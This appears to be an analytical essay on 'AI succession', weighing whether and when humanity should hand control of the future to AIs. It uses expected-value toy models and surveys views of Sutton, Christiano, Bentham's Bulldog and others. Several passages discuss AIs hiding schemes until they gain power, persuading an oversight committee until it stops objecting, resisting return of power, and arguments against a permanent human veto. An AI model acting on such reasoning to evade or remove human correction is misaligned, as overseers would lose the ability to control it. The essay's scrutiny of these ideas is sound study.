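Richard Sutton, a computer scientist who shared the 2024 Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, has argued that people should prepare for AI to succeed them. In a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he said that succession is inevitable because no single authority runs the world, researchers will figure out how intelligence works, they won't stop at the human level, and the most intelligent agents will eventually gain resources and power. He suggested that people could regard these AIs as their offspring and be proud of them.

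Patel replied that parents don't plan their children's whole lives, but do try to give them good values before they have any power. This is a sensible response, since even an inevitable succession could turn out well or badly. Sutton's reasons for expecting a succession don't show that every successor would be worth welcoming. The lack of a world authority makes it harder to stop AI development, but governments and companies can still influence which AIs come first or how they treat people.

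Other advocates treat concern for humanity as a moral failing. Google co-founder Larry Page reportedly called Elon Musk a "speciesist" for worrying that digital minds might displace humans. Williams's essay is a useful answer to that accusation, but people can reject replacement without accepting his views on loyalty. They can object that it would kill them or that nobody consulted them.

Torres doubts that coexistence would last. Advocates could answer such critics by explaining what would protect people who didn't want to be replaced. If the protection were good enough, those people could go on living and having children, and the advocates would be asking humanity to share the future with its successors rather than disappear.

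## Keeping the decision open or trusting the successor to reflect

Christiano would prefer an aligned AI even to a successor that is probably good, mainly because of option value, the worth of keeping a choice open until one knows more. With an aligned AI, people could spend centuries working out what makes life worth living and still hand over the universe at the end. If they handed it over first, they could only hope they had judged correctly. Christiano sees no sign that humanity will have satisfactory answers to these questions by the time it builds AI, so he would rather not depend on having them.

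### A choice in two stages

A simple example illustrates how much the option to wait can be worth. Suppose extinction is worth 0, and a future that people run with aligned AI and never hand over is worth 1. A possible successor is equally likely to be worth 2 or 0.2. People can hand over now, or they can wait to learn the successor's value and then choose. Waiting carries a risk *p* of extinction.

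Handing over now is worth 1.1 on average and never handing over is worth 1, so handing over now is better if those are the only options. But people who wait and survive can hand over if the successor turns out to be worth 2 and keep control if it turns out to be worth 0.2. Waiting is therefore worth (1 − *p*)(0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 1), or 1.5(1 − *p*), which is better than handing over now as long as *p* is below about 27%.

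More generally, let *H* be the expected value of handing over now and *W* the expected value of choosing after learning more, for those who survive. With *e* again the value of extinction, the advantage of waiting disappears when the risk reaches

(*W* − *H*) / (*W* − *e*).

The 27% figure applies if people find out exactly what the successor is like. If they judge it correctly only 80% of the time, *W* falls to 1.32 and the break-even waiting risk falls to 17%. If they are right less than about 56% of the time, they should hand over the future regardless of their verdict, so there is no point in waiting.

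The option is also worthless if nothing people could learn would change their decision. If the successor's future might be worth 0.95 or 0.1 times as much as one under human control, people with a safe aligned AI would keep control either way. The option is worth most to those who think some successors would do far better than humans but can't yet tell which ones, so successionists should be especially keen to wait.

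### Whether anyone would use the option

Keeping the decision open is valuable only if whoever makes it later would decide well. Suppose there is a 50% chance that society after the waiting period will refuse to give up power, whatever it learns. In the example, *W* then falls from 1.5 to 1.25, and the break-even waiting risk falls from 27% to 12%. If the chance that society will act on what it learns is only 20%, *W* is 1.1 and no waiting risk is worth taking.

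Brauner and Grosse-Holz raise a similar problem for the idea that humanity should survive now and decide later whether to spread into space. The people most likely to stay on Earth for moral reasons would have used space fairly well anyway, while callous or malicious rulers, who would do the most harm there, are the least likely to hold back.

For example, suppose a careful society and a callous one are equally likely. Expansion by the careful society has a 90% chance of being worth 1 and a 10% chance of being worth −1, and for the callous society these chances are reversed. Staying home is worth 0. If both societies always expand, the average value is 0. If both would stay home on learning that expansion would be bad, the average is 0.5. If only the careful society would stay home, the average is 0.05, a tenth as much.

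People can also lose an option in practice while formally keeping it. Daniel Kokotajlo, in *Types of handoff to AIs* (2026), distinguishes handing off trust, which means putting AIs in a position where they could do serious harm if they chose to, from handing off decisions. He describes a scenario in which superintelligent AIs must obey a human oversight committee. Whenever the committee objects, the AIs patiently explain why it is wrong, and it ends up agreeing. Eventually the committee stops objecting, and the AIs negotiate a treaty with China largely by themselves. Even if these AIs were perfectly aligned, the committee might no longer be able to decide independently whether to hand over the galaxies.

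### Lock-in under human control

Human control may not keep the future open, because whoever is in charge could use AI to make their values permanent. *AGI and Lock-in* (2023) defines lock-in as an event that greatly narrows the range of likely long-run outcomes. Examples include extinction and a handover to an AI whose values will never change.

The paper argues that once AI can do every task as well and as cheaply as a person, a regime could preserve its values for millions of years. It could store them in digital minds, keep copies in many places and use error correction to stop the data from degrading. If an AI's values might have drifted with experience, the regime could start up an original copy, explain the situation and ask for its judgement. Loyal machines could also replace the soldiers and officials whose support human rulers need. The paper concludes that, barring interference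 from aliens, it is more likely than not that a society could remain stable for a trillion years.

Past dictatorships are weak evidence against this. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" ended after 12 years because it lost a war, but a world government would have no foreign enemies. Machine rulers also need not die as human rulers do. Ageing may matter less than one would expect, however. The paper mentions an analysis by Anders Sandberg, which found that the average dictator would rule for only four more years without ageing. But the dictators in that analysis also faced the threat of coups and invasions.

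The paper mostly discusses whether lock-in is feasible and says much less about whether it is likely, but it does give some reasons why people might choose it. AI could cause decades' worth of upheaval in a single year, so leaders might need very stable institutions just to survive, and making those institutions last much longer might then take little extra effort. Leaders could also begin without deciding exactly what to preserve. Even a 0.1% annual chance of lock-in adds up to a 63% chance within a thousand years.

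In *How to make the future better (other than by reducing extinction risk)*, MacAskill worries about concentrated power partly because a dictator would have nobody left to trade with. If there is a 20% chance that a dictator takes over during the waiting period and locks in a future worth 0.1, *W* in the two-stage example falls to 1.22 and the break-even waiting risk falls to about 10%.

Some stability would help keep options open, though. A society could entrench voting and free debate while leaving nearly everything else open to change. Christiano's argument therefore strongly supports an aligned AI that serves institutions like these, but not one that serves whoever builds it first.

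### The case for reflective AIs

Bentham's Bulldog also worries about lock-in, but reaches nearly the opposite conclusion from Christiano's. He wants the AIs in charge to keep changing their values in response to moral arguments. It isn't obvious to him that having people hold power for a while and then pass it to AIs is safer than having AIs hold it first and pass it back to people.

He would hand over control only to AIs he calls aligned, by which he mainly means that they have no hidden schemes. They would still pursue whatever is morally best, even if people wanted something else. In Christiano's terms, they are carefully selected successors, because people would no longer be in control.

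The first advantage he sees in such AIs is virtue, which developers can aim for directly, as Davidson also argues. He suspects he would prefer the decisions of Anthropic's Claude to those of most presidents, if Claude were coherent enough to do the job. He also expects superintelligent AIs to make better decisions on difficult questions, such as how to divide space without wasting it in a race. Finally, AIs could respond to new dangers faster than any human.

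AIs' speed is a good reason to let them handle emergencies, but a poor reason to give them distant galaxies, which nobody will reach for a very long time. The argument from virtue is more relevant there. Most societies have committed what later generations regarded as terrible wrongs, and Bentham's Bulldog thinks it would be suspicious if ours were an exception. He also expects people to ignore good advice. Many who conclude that eating meat is wrong still eat it, and most people would probably take little notice if a superintelligence told them that wild animal suffering was extremely important.

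He compares three kinds of future. In an optimal world, civilisation uses its resources according to the right values. In a compromise world, civilisation follows a bargain among reasonable moral views. In an unguided world, nobody directs civilisation towards any moral aim, much as today. He guesses that a compromise world is worth less than a tenth of an optimal one, and an unguided world less than a tenth of a compromise one. Reflective AIs would probably achieve an optimal world if there are moral facts and a compromise world if there are none, while continued human control would probably lead to an unguided one.

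### What a 99% risk would mean

On these guesses, an optimal future is worth 1 and the human default at most 0.01. The formula for gambling on a better successor implies that humanity should accept up to a 99% risk of extinction to install reflective AIs. If there are no moral facts and the AIs would achieve only a compromise world worth 0.1, the acceptable risk is still 90%.

Bentham's Bulldog does not recommend any such gamble, and he wants extensive testing before a handover. His figures also give a strong reason for patience. Suppose an optimal world is worth 1 and a compromise world 0.1, and that a hasty handover has a 10% chance of producing the optimal world and a careful one has a 60% chance, with the compromise world resulting otherwise. The hasty handover is then worth 0.19 and the careful one 0.64, so people should accept up to about a 70% risk of extinction while they prepare,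 provided they would really hand over afterwards.

The acceptable risk of 99% comes almost entirely from the low value Bentham's Bulldog gives to human control. Cutting the successor's value from 1 to 0.64 lowers the acceptable risk only to about 98%. If human control were worth 0.5 and the successor still 0.64, it would fall to 22%. MacAskill is less pessimistic about human control, but he estimates that a surviving civilisation would achieve under 10% of the best feasible value. That still implies an acceptable risk above 90% if the successor were certain to achieve all of it.

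These results don't show that either writer is wrong. If value is fussy, a peaceful and prosperous human future could be worth very little compared with the best one. But neither estimate is based on an observed future, and small changes in the assumptions about what is valuable could raise the human default from 0.01 to 0.5. A calculation that sensitive is a very poor reason to take a risk that would be expected to kill nearly eight billion people. Anyone who is surer that this gamble is wrong than that human control is worth only 0.01 should reject either the estimate or the idea that adding up value can settle the matter.

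Sharing the galaxies would be less dangerous. If people kept control and gave reflective AIs half of the universe to use optimally, the total value would be 0.5 + (0.5 × 0.01), or about 0.505. The highest risk worth taking to give the AIs the other half too would then be just under 50%. Even someone who accepts these figures therefore has good reason to try to negotiate a split before considering such a risk.

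### If there are moral facts

Christiano warns that no law makes the universe tend towards goodness and that greater intelligence doesn't imply greater moral value. Bentham's Bulldog, in *Can AI do philosophy?*, partly agrees. He gives about 60% odds that people could in principle build AIs that discover the right answers to important moral questions. He thinks general intelligence might bring philosophical ability with it, as it did when humans evolved. But he accepts that an AI with the wrong starting points might reason its way to consistent but mistaken beliefs.

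Discovering moral facts would not make an AI act on them, so the proposal also requires developers to give AIs a lasting desire to do what is right, whatever that turns out to be. If they can, Christiano's warning does not count against the resulting AI, though it is still a good reason not to trust an AI just because it is intelligent.

Some people might care about particular things, such as protecting the environment, and not want to follow surprising moral facts. Bentham's Bulldog replies that if something is objectively worth caring about, a wiser version of yourself would care about it, which gives you a reason to care now. He compares this to learning that your drink contains poison. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because learning about the poison doesn't change your desire to stay alive, whereas moral reflection might change what you ultimately want.

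A reader of the essay on Forethought's site asked why an AI aligned with human values would endorse a different morality, and whether it would become misaligned if it discovered that those values were wrong. The AI would not have to change its aims if its developers had told it from the start to do what is objectively good. In a Forethought podcast, Bentham's Bulldog leans towards that instruction over telling AIs to do what humans would want on reflection, though he expects both to lead to the same outcome eventually. If he is right, an aligned AI that helps people reflect would also reach that outcome as long as people followed its advice, so handing over the future would help mainly if people would not follow it.

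A mistake could also be worse than failing to reach the best future. Total utilitarians might fill the galaxies with barely happy minds, which could be worse than nothing on critical-level views. Suppose a reflective AI has a 60% chance of creating a future worth 1 and a 40% chance of making a mistake worth −1. Giving it control has an expected value of 0.2, still above the 0.01 for human control. At even odds, the expected value would be zero, and human control would be slightly better.

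### If there are no moral facts

If there are no moral facts, the AI has no correct answer to discover. In that case, Bentham's Bulldog would want it to follow a kind of parliament of the moral theories people would hold after ideal reflection. If half of people would become total utilitarians, for example, total utilitarianism would get half the seats.

This is quite close to an aligned AI that serves everyone, since both take their aim from what people would want if they thought more carefully. But Christiano's version lets people do the reflecting and change their minds, whereas a handover lets the AI predict the result and act on it. Without independent moral facts, the AI can claim to know better than people only about what they would come to want and how to achieve it. That makes it harder to justify removing their ability to correct it.

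One reader on Forethought's site doubted that the AI would have enough information. He wrote that people often told him why he had voted for Brexit and were always wrong, so he didn't see how even a superintelligence could infer his values from that vote. Another reader suggested a comprehensive census of values. A census could record what people want now, but not how their views would change after many years of thought.

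Reflection might also make moral views more consistent than people want them to be. Bentham's Bulldog answers that if rationality requires consistency, people should welcome this, and if it doesn't, a good philosopher would see no need to insist on it. But an AI might value consistency only because its training rewarded it. The people who graded its arguments may have preferred tidy theories without deciding that an AI should use such theories to govern the universe.

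It is also unclear who should decide whether moral facts exist. He would ask the AI once there is good evidence that it is an excellent philosopher. A reader of *Can AI do philosophy?* predicted that a superintelligence would say there are no moral facts, and that philosophers who believe in them would reject its answer.

### Checking an AI before giving up control

Bentham's Bulldog sets six conditions for handing over most critical decisions. For each condition, the table lists the check he suggests, or an obvious one where he gives none, and a way the check could fail.

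| Condition | Possible check | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| No hidden schemes | Watch the AI when it could gain by misbehaving, or read its motives from its internal workings | An AI that expects to gain the universe has every reason to behave well until then, and the tools for reading motives may miss something |
| Skill at philosophy | Ask philosophers to compare it with the best humans, and design benchmarks | Judges may reward persuasive arguments or views they already share |
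| Willingness to change its values | Present new arguments and see whether it revises its views | It may stop listening once nobody can overrule it |
| Coherence | Ask about the same choice in many different settings over a long period | Its preferences may be stable in familiar settings but not in new ones |
| Great intelligence | Test it on difficult problems with answers people can verify | Success there may not carry over to moral questions |
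| A good record on smaller decisions | Let it run a company, then advise on larger decisions | A company has laws, customers and owners to restrain it |

Some of these conditions are in tension. An AI must be willing to change its deepest values, but only for good reasons, so the people testing it must be able to recognize good reasons, which becomes harder the more intelligent the AI is. Intelligence is probably the easiest condition to check, but it makes hidden schemes harder to detect.

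Bentham's Bulldog considers testing philosophical skill beyond the human level by having human philosophers grade AIs on their reasoning, then having the best of those AIs grade the next generation, and so on. This could work because people can often recognise better philosophy than they can write. But errors could build up. If each generation had a 5% chance of introducing a serious error that later ones failed to notice, the chance of avoiding such errors for ten generations would be only about 60%. Fin Moorhouse, who interviewed him on the Forethought podcast, was sceptical that this repeated self-evaluation would work well enough. Graders might also reject conclusions that seemed weird, which could lock in something mediocre.

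The second plan, from the researcher Carl Shulman, is for developers to build several superintelligences that reason in different ways, such as by giving more or less weight to intuition. They would see which did best on questions with checkable answers, such as forecasts, and then ask those AIs about ethics. This would at least test the AIs against something other than opinion. However, a way of reasoning that predicts elections well may not help with population ethics, where the answer could depend on starting with the right intuitions.

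Agreement among AIs built in very different ways would be better evidence than any one AI's conclusion. That agreement would be weaker evidence if they had all learned from the same writing, since they could share the same blind spots.

### Who could overrule the AI

Having AIs advise and humans decide would avoid relying completely on these tests. Bentham's Bulldog accepts this for a transitional period, but thinks a permanent human veto would be like letting a beginner veto Magnus Carlsen's chess moves.

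Chess players agree on what counts as winning, though, and the main reason for a veto over AI is that the AI might have the wrong aim. Suppose 95% of an AI's proposals would each do one unit of good and 5% would each do 50 units of harm. Without a veto, the average proposal does 1.55 units of harm. If humans wrongly block half of the good proposals but also block 90% of the bad ones, the average proposal does 0.225 units of good. If each bad proposal would do only one unit of harm, the same veto reduces the average benefit from 0.9 units to 0.47. A veto is therefore most useful when the AI could make a catastrophic mistake, such as an irreversible decision about the galaxies.

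Readers on Forethought's site also worried about the people who control the AIs. One argued that governments and companies can rewrite an AI's entire mind, so powerful groups could create huge numbers of digital voters to support their interests. Bentham's Bulldog answered that AIs controlled by such groups presumably wouldn't be virtuous. The reader replied that a company could make its AIs virtuous to win people's trust, then take control of them after the handover.

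This objection is strong, because testing an AI's character does not prevent someone from changing it later. A seventh condition would be that no small group can alter the AI after testing. Bentham's Bulldog suggests an international project, or requiring AIs from rival companies to agree before any plan goes ahead, with outside investigators checking for collusion. These safeguards would make a takeover harder, though one reader thought a conspiracy could still manipulate all the models.

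Another reader doubted that AIs could be trusted with life-and-death decisions, because they have no bodies and don't face extinction. But personal danger can distort moral judgement as well as inform it, and people also make decisions whose consequences fall only on future generations. It matters more that the AI gives proper weight to harms it will never suffer.

### Keeping nearby space

Bentham's Bulldog thinks his deal, which leaves nearby space to humans and the rest to AIs, would satisfy most people. He argues that few people care much about distant galaxies, especially since reaching them would take so long, and that most would be content as long as the AIs did nothing horrifying there.

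Under the deal, people could still change their minds about how to live on Earth, but not about what happens to most of the universe. They might regret this if they later came to care about distant galaxies, or if the AIs filled those galaxies with barely happy minds. Humans could also do terrible things in their own region, but he thinks the deal is worth that risk. People could keep more options open by handing over distant regions in stages and withholding later ones if the AIs used the first badly. This would work only while people still had the power to withhold them.

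### Taking control back

Bentham's Bulldog would like any early handover to be reversible through a legal process similar to a constitutional convention. An AI-written critique that a reader posted on Forethought's site argues that this reversibility is illusory, because no law could force a vastly more intelligent AI that controls the infrastructure to give up power.

Kokotajlo distinguishes between handing off decisions to AIs and handing off trust. People can hand off many decisions and still take them back, provided that the AIs couldn't seize control if they tried. Once people have also handed off trust, they can take decisions back only if the AIs let them. He expects leaders to hand off trust too early, while the danger is still high, and decisions too late, after human involvement has mostly become a source of delay. One commenter on *Types of handoff to AIs* found the distinction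 hard to draw, since employees could also destroy their company if they all acted together. The comparison suggests that dividing power among AIs that are unlikely to act together could be a practical safeguard.

A temporary handover might preserve more options than waiting. *Three thoughts on civilisational handoff* (2026) describes hypothetical AIs that would make civilisation's most important decisions, pursue limited goals by cautious means and perhaps later return power to humans. These AIs might be able to negotiate slower AI development than human leaders could.

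In the two-stage example, suppose waiting under human control carries a 30% risk of extinction. Waiting is then worth 1.05, slightly less than the 1.1 from handing over permanently now. If temporary AI rule cut the risk to 5%, but had a 10% chance of becoming permanent and producing a future worth 0.2, it would be worth about 1.30, the most of the three options. It would rank first only if the AIs were very likely to return control.

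People would also have to be able to take control back. The post recommends keeping human institutions in place for this reason, but a commenter warned that the institutions could remain after their members had lost the ability to govern. Reviewing an AI's plans doesn't teach people to make their own, and the better the AIs performed, the more wasteful it would seem for people to keep practising. A plan for returning power would have to let humans make some difficult decisions themselves throughout the handover, even if the AIs would make better ones.

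### A good successor as a fallback

Christiano's plan B is a fallback in case alignment turns out to be too difficult. It requires an AI that people could expect to do good even if they couldn't reliably make it follow instructions. The reflective AIs that Bentham's Bulldog wants may not be available for this plan, because developers who can't prevent hidden schemes can't meet the first condition.

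Research on good successors could be valuable even if people never use one. Suppose holding out for aligned AI carries a 30% risk of extinction, so it is worth 0.7. An available successor is equally likely to be worth 0.9 or 0.2, an average of 0.55, so without further information people should hold out. If research revealed which, they could hand over the future in the good case and hold out in the bad one, for an average of 0.8. The research would be worth as much as reducing the risk of extinction from 30% to 20%.

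This is why Christiano can put aligned AI first and still guess that identifying good successors is the highest-impact question in moral philosophy. Very few people have worked on it, and the answer would be little use after somebody had built the successor. He is also a bit scared of the topic, because it seems to give people an excuse to hope for the best. A company that wanted to build an unsafe AI could easily persuade itself that it had found a good successor.

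As a related precaution, MacAskill recommends in *How to make the future better (other than by reducing extinction risk)* that developers try to ensure that even an AI that took over would treat humans well and build a more flourishing civilisation than it otherwise would. This would improve the outcome if alignment failed, without anyone having to choose a handover in advance. It could also make holding out more attractive, because an AI takeover would be less bad if the gamble failed.
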